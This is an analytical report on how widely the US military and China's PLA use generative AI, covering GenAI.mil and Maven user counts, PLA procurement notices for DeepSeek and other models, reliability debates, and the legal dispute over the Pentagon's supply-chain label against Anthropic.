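The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful. Michael dated it to December 2025, but Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. Neither date fits NIPRGPT's record. The chatbot had attracted more than 80,000 people from the Air Force and Space Force alone by about September 2024, and 700,000 from across the department by December 2025. Officials may have kept quoting the early NIPRGPT count after it was out of date. The 80,000 could instead be the number of people active at a particular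 time, but then it should not be compared with a running total of everyone who has ever logged in.

Comparing cumulative user totals shows roughly twofold growth, from 700,000 to 1.5 million, while the official account implies nearly nineteenfold growth. Including people who had used only CamoGPT or AskSage in the earlier total would lower the growth factor slightly. Some early GenAI.mil users also came from NIPRGPT, because the Air Force told NIPRGPT's users to move their work to GenAI.mil or another approved system.

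The growth was still large. Even if all 700,000 NIPRGPT users had moved to GenAI.mil, a million of the people counted by September would be new to the Air Force's chatbot, and some of them new to any military chatbot. GenAI.mil also grew faster. It passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, while NIPRGPT took a year and a half to reach 700,000. The department had put the portal on every desktop, told everyone to use it and supplied a newer model. Because an official order can produce many first logins, the number of people who keep using the portal is a better measure of its success than the number who have tried it.

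### Evidence of time saved

The most often repeated official claim is Michael's example of a report to Congress that takes five hours instead of 200. He was imagining a user talking about the tool ("Let me load all the papers onto it"), and he gave no title, office or date. He was also describing a draft. Staff would still have to check each figure and get the text approved, which takes up much of the time in official writing. Glassman's story about a team's best report in five years is equally hard to check. Rogelberg asked the department about such claims and got no response.

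Even if Michael's example held for every report the department owes Congress, the savings would be small for an organization of about 3 million people. The most recent count Rogelberg cites, from 2020, is about 1,400 reports a year. Saving 195 hours on each would free about 273,000 hours, the yearly work of some 130 full-time employees. Half a million regular users would save almost as much in a single working day if each saved half an hour on emails and memos. If GenAI.mil saves time on a large scale, the savings probably come from small, routine tasks that nobody times.

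Michael Kanaan, an Air Force major who was then the CDAO's deputy information chief, predicted something like this to a Pentagon advisory board before the portal existed. He said the deepest effects would come in "back-office functions", at least at first, and that people overlooked them because they weren't glamorous.

In June the CDAO said that staff were cutting "many tasks from months to days", but did not name the tasks. Michael said his office writes case studies of how people use the portal and spreads the successful uses to other units. Those case studies would be better evidence, but studies of successes would still leave out the drafts that people threw away and the errors that someone else had to fix. A survey of private companies cited by Rogelberg suggests how common such problems might be. More than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the job by hand, and only 9 percent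 trusted the technology with complex tasks.

### Maven and the use of models in operations

Besides office chatbots, the US military uses the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for intelligence and operations. The system combines many streams of data in a single display that commanders and their staffs use to follow events and plan. The software company Palantir is its main contractor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that "Maven" also refers to a wider programme, which includes software that recognises objects in images.

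Every combatant command, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function, now uses Maven. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in a March memo, which gives it a settled place in the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). By September, staff were also using it for logistics, readiness, supply and budget data. It had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

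Maven's user base has grown quickly. CSIS reported more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for over two years. At that rate, Maven would have had about 125,000 users by September 2026. DefenseScoop reported an official figure of more than 100,000 that month, so Palantir's claim looks roughly right, if slightly high. Some of these people must also use GenAI.mil, but no official has said how many, so adding the two totals would count some people twice.

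People who use Maven are not necessarily using a language model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes Maven as a system of machine learning and computer vision that picks out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. This older kind of AI classifies what is in a picture, and an analyst could use it without ever querying a chatbot.

Maven has included language models, however. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton reported a March interview with Colonel Arlon Smith, who runs a Marine Corps modernisation project. He said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven because the department had recently issued guidance against Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that Maven offered a language model, but much weaker evidence of how many people had used it, for what, or which model replaced it.

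Larger claims have come out of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds" so that people could decide which targets to strike. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from the association SOAA, quotes him at length, but he did not specify the kind of AI. His description would fit image recognition, database search or language models.

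Michael gave a narrower account in June. He said that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that software then helps to choose when to strike, based on the weather, the position of friendly forces and available resources. This seems to conflict with GAO's description of Maven as picking out potential targets, though Michael may have meant only that people decide the final list, even when software has found the candidates. Neither man said that a language model had proposed a target.

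### Audits and surveys

Independent reviews of several of these programmes in 2026 have mostly examined how the department bought them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 federal AI purchases in depth, including NIPRGPT and Maven, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which approaches would bring the best return. It also found that the department did not systematically record what it learned from buying AI, because its policies did not require it to. The department agreed to change this.

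The department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capability as fast as possible. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, because the contracts did not specify those deliverables in enough detail. They have since been adding performance measures to follow-on contracts. Maven's managers also began awarding small contracts to several companies so they could test the products before committing to a larger purchase.

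GAO did not measure whether NIPRGPT or Maven made anyone faster or more accurate, and its 13 cases were not a representative sample. It did report that the General Services Administration, a civilian agency that runs a chatbot platform for other agencies, wanted to pay by usage rather than by licence because it expected that most employees would not use the tool extensively. Mazol's estimate that fewer than a third of GenAI.mil's users use it heavily is consistent with that expectation.

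In June, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced that the department's inspector general would check whether the department had acted on earlier recommendations about AI. The announcement's list of earlier reports includes a classified February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery and maps, had integrated Maven. None of the listed reports is about GenAI.mil, and no audit of the portal seems to be public.

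A representative survey of service members would help show how many find the tools useful and how often the answers are wrong, but none seems to be public. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of how they use AI, though the Pentagon is exempt. GAO's auditors used a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon projects to choose which ones to study.

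## How widely the PLA uses generative AI

Nobody outside the PLA appears to know how many of its people use generative AI. Chinese official and military media do not seem to have published a total, or even an estimate like those Pentagon officials give in speeches. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, summarised the articles on generative AI and intelligence work in PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper. The newspaper's writers speculated about what ChatGPT and similar models could do for analysts and commanders. Haver's summaries do not show how many analysts or commanders had such a model.

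Outside researchers have relied on purchase notices, patents, academic papers and suppliers' advertising. These sources are strong evidence that many parts of the PLA want language models and are trying them out. They provide much less evidence about how many people use the resulting tools, or how often.

### Counting the requests

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown built the largest collection of purchase documents. They used a list of keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick out the AI-related notices among those the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The model also translated the notices into English. The researchers then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. The collection contains more than 9,000 documents.

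That number, sometimes used to gauge the PLA's demand for AI, is a poor measure of its demand for language models because it includes sonar software, face-recognition cameras and much else. The researchers did not count requests by technique or task, because many notices gave too little detail and others combined several techniques. They also largely left out requests about education, training and engineering, which they plan to cover in later papers, though a unit might well want a chatbot in those areas.

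The 9,000 figure counts documents, including early disclosures that a unit intends to buy something and the tenders that may follow, so one project can appear more than once. McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 award notices from the same two years, for awards to 1,560 different organisations. There was roughly one award notice for every three requests, but this isn't a reliable measure of how many requests succeeded, because some requests are duplicates and the PLA may not publish every award.

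Haver's study is narrower and more useful for generative AI. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchase records of the PLA and China's defence industry, mostly from late 2023 onward. Chinese documents often use the phrase "large model", which can also refer to non-generative AI, so Haver counted a large model as generative only where other information confirmed it.

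Haver then looked for purchases meant for intelligence work and found three likely cases, plus fifteen plausible ones whose documents were too vague to confirm. Haver judged that the buyer was probably a PLA body in only one of the three likely cases, a system to spot outbreaks of infectious disease from online information. In another, a research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC wanted tools to prepare documents for a model used in science and technology intelligence. In the third, from April 2025, an unnamed buyer in either the PLA or the defence industry wanted a model to answer questions and write reports from news sites and social media.

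Probasco and colleagues also describe a request for a system that uses a language model to detect disease outbreaks. The wording they quote is almost identical to the wording Haver quotes, so both are very probably describing the same purchase. Because studies that draw on the same portal will find some of the same notices, adding their totals would exaggerate the evidence.

DeepSeek's models began to appear in large numbers in military and defence-industry purchase records in early 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek, significantly more than to Qwen or Zhipu's ChatGLM. Several of the references came from the same documents, so there were fewer purchases than references. The Jamestown Foundation, which reviewed the PLA's procurement platform that October, found "dozens" of distinct documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools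 built on DeepSeek. The two periods overlap by only about a month, so demand seems to have lasted beyond the initial excitement.

Requests for DeepSeek were still a tiny share of the PLA's procurement notices. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to the foundation, or about three million over the roughly 125 working days in six months. Even if "dozens" meant 99, fewer than one notice in 30,000 asked for DeepSeek. The comparison is limited because a notice for vegetables counts as much as one for a command system, and a military that had fully adopted language models would still publish far more notices for everything else. But it suggests that units did not routinely add a model to whatever they were buying.

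The studies disagree about when the PLA first asked for DeepSeek's models. The earliest document Haver found dates from February 2025, just after the R1 model made the company famous. Probasco and colleagues also mention such requests, but their collection ends in December 2024. Haver may have missed some early notices, or Probasco and colleagues may have drawn on later documents. If the PLA was asking for DeepSeek in 2024, some of its buyers were following Chinese AI closely before the company was widely known.

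In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick announced a Georgetown study of the PLA's purchases of language models, based on three years of documents. It may provide a better count, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### What units have asked for

The best-documented requests cover both office work and uses much closer to combat. Many of the recent ones come from the House committees' November report, and IANS described them individually. The table places each request on the ladder of adoption and gives its date where available. IANS gave no year for the notices from May and July, but they appear to date from 2026.

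| Task | What the unit wanted | Date | Step reached | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | October 2024 | Requested | IANS |
| Disease warning | A generative model that monitors online information | November 2024 | Bids ranked in December 2024 | Haver |
| Translation and document analysis | A DeepSeek system that also drafts text and answers questions | August 2025 | Requested | McFaul and Bresnick |
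| Command | Servers for a command system, able to support Qwen and DeepSeek | January 2026 | Requested | IANS |
| Software and agents | Four model families on a network without internet access | May, apparently 2026 | Request for comments | IANS |
| Hospital records | DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally | July, apparently 2026 | Requested | IANS |
| Drone control | A DeepSeek-based system for commanding a group of unmanned vehicles | Not given | Requested | McFaul and Bresnick |

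The office request is the closest Chinese parallel to the chatbots that the US services built for themselves. The buyer wanted to adapt the GLM models for local use, and the notice came out about four months after the Air Force opened NIPRGPT. IANS did not name the unit or say how many people the system was for, and an office network could connect one headquarters or a whole region.

Translation seems to be one of the most popular tasks. The unit that requested the August 2025 system also wanted it to extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time worked only with text, so the image work would probably have needed other software. Earlier requests collected by Probasco and colleagues include rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, live translation of English audio and video, and automatic weekly and monthly reports on the information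 gathered. Older translation software can do some of this work without an LLM.

The command request sounds the most alarming and is among the hardest to interpret. The military was buying servers for an "intelligent command information system" that had to support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. The system could help a commander choose between plans, or it could be a better way to search reports and draft orders. Because the request was for development work, it also doesn't show that anyone relies on the system yet. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for software to support commanders' decisions. At least one was for following world events rather than directing a battle, and it sought to combine "large foundation models" that could handle video, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

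The May project is the most ambitious of the office and engineering requests. It required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to work on an internal network with no internet connection, where staff would use them to write software and build agents. The Pentagon had opened its own tool for building agents two months earlier, on an unclassified network. But the Chinese document was a request for comments, which buyers normally use to test requirements before they invite bids, so the project may not have reached the stage of a full request.

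The medical request was for help writing patient records, checking their quality and making clinical decisions. Civilian hospitals want the same things. A military that runs a large hospital system can adopt a lot of generative AI without changing how it fights.

A language model is a less obvious choice for drone control because it is slow by the standards of flight software and can produce a different answer each time. A more plausible design would have the model turn an operator's instruction into a list of tasks and leave the flying to other programs, but McFaul and Bresnick did not describe the design of the DeepSeek-based system they found. A Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and purchase documents, summarised in The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*, found projects on robotic dogs and on drone swarms that recognise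 targets by themselves. The share of that evidence that comes from papers and patents is not stated.

Several requests concern propaganda and influence. McFaul and Bresnick found one for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. Probasco and colleagues describe one for an LLM that would collect information online about the targets of influence operations, and another for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another buyer wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so the targets may include people inside China. The PLA already ran such campaigns by other means. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the Pentagon's account of proxy accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens during military exercises in 2024. Generative AI could make such accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot.

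PLA units have also requested DeepSeek for a cyber range and, in one PLA laboratory, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. These examples show a variety of uses but cannot show a trend, because the House committees and the Georgetown researchers selected them from larger collections to make points about American businesses and chip exports. The committees were not trying to take a representative sample of what the PLA buys. None of the five main findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report is about PLA adoption, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories among the report's sources.

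### Reports of models in use

The strongest public claim that the PLA is using generative AI, rather than trying to buy it, concerns hospitals. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* adds that PLA hospitals were using the models to suggest treatment plans to doctors, and that the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, also had them. It described the effort as an apparent experiment that might come before riskier uses.

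The reports suggest that the PLA was piloting generative AI in those hospitals or had made it available there. They do not show routine use, because a hospital can announce a new system that its doctors rarely open. The apparent 2026 notice for hospital records could mean that other hospitals wanted what the first ones had, or that the military was still looking for a system that worked well.

Suppliers' claims are another kind of evidence. TRS, a Chinese data company, said in its 2024 annual report that customers for its open-source intelligence model included "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. Haver inferred from this that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek's models for intelligence. A named customer in an annual report is better evidence than a request, but TRS had an incentive to make its customer list sound impressive, and a university might have bought the model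 to study it.

Patents show what Chinese military engineers have designed. In October 2024 a research academy of NORINCO, the land-weapons maker, applied to patent a method for adapting a version of ChatGLM to military intelligence work. The engineers proposed to build nine sets of training data from public sources, human sources, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. Military specialists would check and update the examples used for fine-tuning. The system would also add material to each question from a continuously updated store of recent intelligence. An analyst would fill in a template that gave the model a role, an instruction, some context, the data to work on and the form of answer required.

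The design is sensible and uses techniques common in civilian companies. The engineers claimed that the model could help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to checking whether a report had been accurate, but a patent application is weak evidence that it can. Haver found other patent applications from PLA institutions, including one for a method of turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs and one for an agent that would process satellite images on request. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that many such projects draw on the outputs of American models.

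Some researchers have moved from designs to piloting, at least on a small scale. In June 2024 a group from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described a model for open-source intelligence that they had built from a version of Meta's Llama. They claimed that it could support intelligence analysis, planning, training and command decisions. Their article does not establish that an intelligence unit adopted it.

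### The argument over reliability

PLA authors have been debating generative AI since shortly after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023 PLA Daily suggested that ChatGPT could comb the internet for analysts in peacetime and assemble battlefield reports in war. By August 2024 a writer in the same paper was more cautious, comparing large models to encyclopedias because they can draw only on their training data. Such a model cannot report where an enemy brigade moved this morning unless someone supplies that information. Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this limitation, but the model's answers then depend on how good and how recent the intelligence is.

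Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences have given some of the clearest warnings. In 2023 one group wrote that no generative AI models had been made for intelligence on defence technology, and that there was too little suitable text to train one, partly because training on state secrets creates problems. The group also warned that foreign governments could plant fake technical documents to mislead Chinese analysts. It recommended that the PLA introduce the technology gradually and measure whether it worked. Another group at the academy wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT-like tools could greatly improve intelligence in command systems, but that their limits could have catastrophic consequences. Even the researchers who built a model on Llama wrote that current LLMs hallucinated too much for direct use in open-source intelligence.

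DeepSeek's models gave the optimists new arguments. Authors at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) wrote that the models could combine radar, satellite and drone data into a live picture of electronic signals, so that commanders could jam or evade faster. They also argued that the models were efficient enough for units to run near the front, where jamming may cut the link to a distant data centre. A paper in the journal Aerospace Technology described DeepSeek as about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, small enough for platforms such as drones.

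These comparisons deserve some scepticism. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or the energy it took to train, so Chinese researchers can only have compared DeepSeek with estimates. The full version of R1 has 671 billion weights and needs a rack-sized server, so it could not run on a drone. DeepSeek also published much smaller models that a drone might carry, but they are considerably weaker.

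The critics have made a similar mistake. Experts at the PLA Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy argued that R1 was too big for small autonomous platforms and that V3 was a more compact alternative, though weaker at reasoning and prone to unstable or risky tactical suggestions. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full models are the same size. The experts may have meant compressed versions. Even so, some of the PLA's published debate reflects a poor understanding of the models, at least as the Jamestown Foundation reports it.

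Defence research institutes raised more solid problems in their evaluations. Besides the delays and the trouble reproducing results, they noted that tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions. The small samples matter most for judging the supporters' claims. If a model recommends a good plan in nine trials out of ten, its true success rate could be from a little over half to nearly perfect. An officer deciding whether to trust it with targets would need hundreds of trials, preferably including some with an opponent trying to mislead it.

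Other analysts feared that DeepSeek's openness could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the model, and that its opaque reasoning would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a lethal decision. Supporters proposed verifying the model across several sites, watermarking its outputs so they could be traced, and tightening login checks, but none of these measures would stop the model from giving authorized officers bad advice.

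Many of the people promoting DeepSeek seem to have listed its faults as well, so opinion does not appear to divide neatly between NUDT and other institutions. The Jamestown Foundation cites the same NUDT conference paper for the energy savings and the three safeguards, and the same Aerospace Technology paper for the model's speed and for weaknesses in testing. Engineers normally report both strengths and faults, and doing so makes their enthusiasm more credible. But the foundation relied on only a handful of papers, and officers with stronger objections may have chosen not to publish them.

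Haver also identifies political bias as a risk, one that PLA authors are less free to discuss. Chinese rules require public models to respect the Communist Party's positions, and a military model might also learn from analysts' reports that flatter official views. An intelligence officer who asked such a model about morale in Taiwan could get the answer the Party prefers. American models have biases too, but a user who suspects bias can compare answers from competing companies' models, though this helps only if those models don't all share the same constraint.

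### How large the use could be

The evidence supports the view that the PLA is experimenting broadly with generative AI, but outsiders cannot measure how deep those experiments go. Requests come from hospitals, laboratories, offices and command staffs. If the notices without a year are from 2026, requests were still appearing about seventeen months after the first DeepSeek notices that Haver found. These records would not show wait times, failed tenders or unpopular trials.

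The number of procurement notices does not show how many people in the PLA use generative AI, because one notice can serve a single office or an entire command. The PLA has about two million active members. A hundred projects with 50 users each would reach 5,000 people, or 0.25 percent of the force, while a hundred with 5,000 users each would reach 25 percent. The published record fits both equally well. GenAI.mil began with one supplier's model, so a PLA portal of that size could leave little more trace in a procurement archive than a small pilot.

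Secret purchases and free downloads make the PLA's use of generative AI look smaller than it is. But researchers may make it look larger by counting a project twice or counting one that failed, and nobody knows which effect is bigger.

There is some indirect evidence that the PLA has no force-wide service. In 2026, separate units still seem to have been asking for their own servers and copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, even for common tasks such as writing records. They would have had less reason to do this if the PLA had a shared portal that worked well. This evidence is weak, because a shared service might not reach every closed network, and American units kept some of their own chatbots after GenAI.mil opened.

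Follow-up contracts would be better evidence of use than new requests, because a unit that pays for a second year of maintenance or for more user accounts probably has people who use the system. No published count of such contracts seems to exist.

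## Access to the most capable models

User counts and purchase notices don't measure how good the models are. Ten thousand people with a strong model may get more done than a million with a weak one, so the comparison also has to cover how capable each military's models are, how soon after release it gets them, which networks they run on, and what conditions suppliers attach.

A military can have access to a model on some of its systems but not others. In 2025 the Pentagon used Claude, one of the strongest models available, on classified systems, but Claude was never offered on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal open to all staff.

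### American laboratories under contract

In July 2025 the CDAO announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling from the company's later dispute with the Pentagon. The department could spend much less than the four ceilings, which together came to eight times the budget of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell.

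Anthropic had a head start in classified work. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national-security customers and supplied through partners' platforms. In September 2026 Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the problem was not specific to Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind and the leader changes every month.

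GenAI.mil also began with a single supplier, Google. On February 9, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that a custom ChatGPT would join Gemini on the portal, but staff did not get it until August 31, when Grok also arrived. OpenAI wrote that its models on the portal had built-in safeguards while "supporting all lawful uses", and that it would not use the department's data to train its public or commercial models.

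A separate set of agreements covers secret and higher networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The release is undated, but DefenseScoop reported it on May 1, 2026. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are better known for chips and cloud services than for frontier models, so the agreements include companies that host models as well as those that build them. All eight agreed to deploy their technology "for lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused.

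The department announced only that the eight companies "will provide resources" to deploy their AI on secret and higher networks, although Breaking Defense described the AI as already approved for those networks. After an agreement is signed, each model must still be installed and cleared for use. Some of that work was evidently complete by September, when Michael described staff using both ChatGPT and Grok in the Maven Smart System.

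| Supplier | GenAI.mil (sensitive unclassified) | Secret and higher networks |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Since December 2025 | Agreement, May 2026 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Since August 31, 2026 | Agreement, May 2026; in Maven by September |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI (Grok) | Since August 31, 2026 | Agreement, May 2026; in Maven by September |
| Reflection (open models) | Not announced | Agreement, May 2026 |
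| Anthropic (Claude) | Planned, then dropped | Claude Gov from March 2025; about 90 percent moved to other models by September 2026 |

Military staff may not get the same service as civilians who use a model with the same name. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the tools around the model, saying that GenAI.mil had no programming interface (a way for other software to call the model), could not work inside an email inbox, and did not let the official build agents. The portal has had an agent builder since March, so the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a military can have a frontier model and still get much less out of it than a private subscriber does.

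### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute grew out of the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to accept the phrase "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were already in the department's existing terms, which allowed it to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations.

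Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given how serious a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

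Hegseth held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that no supplier should add limits of its own. In January 2026 he ordered that every AI contract include the phrase "any lawful use". At a meeting on February 24 he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, under which he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

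Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department formalized the label on March 3 and then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

The supply-risk label allows the Department of War to exclude a supplier whose products could be used for sabotage or subversion. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of a hearing in the case, Parloff (2026) called the label's use against Anthropic unprecedented. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic lawyer Kelly Dunbar said that the government usually reserves the label for companies from adversary countries, and that the Pentagon could just not buy Claude if it didn't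 meet the Pentagon's needs.

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo, which argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the model was a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change once the department has installed it and that Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what staff type into it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which were only terms in a contract. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque.

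Two other complaints concerned the company's behaviour. Michael said that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role" in operations. He later traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. If he remembered the meeting correctly, the worry was reasonable, because an officer should not have to wait for a company's response during an operation. The other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Before the department imposed the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection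 to that use, and Michael did not identify any step the company had taken to stop it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, which sent the case to two courts. One law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national-security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in Northern California, blocked the measures early in the case and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows.

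Lin based much of her reasoning on what officials did around the same time. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential a few days before he declared it a danger. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. She found these actions hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But she wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier, so her ruling did not put Claude back on any military network.

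Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

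Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. He assumed Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions determine whether the law applies. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, including "sabotage", and concluded that it means deception and subversion. In her view, the law does not cover a supplier that openly states its restrictions and keeps to them.

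The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which it considered a narrower law. The judges disagreed more directly about motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term and that its views on AI regulation played no part.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the fact that an installed model does not change. Lin took it as proof that Anthropic could not interfere. Katsas answered that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". It will want each new version, and Anthropic's training decides how that version behaves. Both points are sound, because a supplier has no power over a model it has already delivered but still has a great deal over the next one. That power matters more when models go out of date within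 months.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court does not seem to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

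### Access that depends on consent

Anthropic declined to change its terms, and the Pentagon then removed a model it could have kept using under the old terms. The company's consent mattered because the department wanted something new, an unrestricted deployment on GenAI.mil.

The removal took more than half a year. On September 10, just after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, and he offered no test results. But the department found two replacements within months. This was possible only because several American companies make models of roughly similar quality.

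Switching suppliers would not help the Pentagon if every frontier laboratory drew the same line as Anthropic. The other laboratories accepted the Pentagon's wording, but some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being declared a national-security threat. Fear of that label could keep suppliers compliant, or make the next company more wary of taking military work at all.

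Supporters of the Pentagon's position think the need for certainty outweighs this. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of a mission-critical model "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good argument for choosing a different supplier, but a weaker one for barring every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic, since most of that business has nothing to do with whether a weapon works.

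### What the PLA can download

The PLA can avoid such arguments for a large share of the models it might want. Because the leading Chinese laboratories publish most of their weights, a unit with suitable servers can install a new model the day it comes out, and the developer may never know. The request apparently from May 2026 was for four Chinese model families on a network without internet access. Doing the same with closed American models would be difficult because every company would have to agree.

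The PLA can also use American open-weight models. The Academy of Military Sciences group, for example, built an intelligence model from Meta's Llama. The Pentagon could download Chinese models just as easily, but it is very unlikely to trust them, especially while congressional committees are trying to keep them out of federal contract work.

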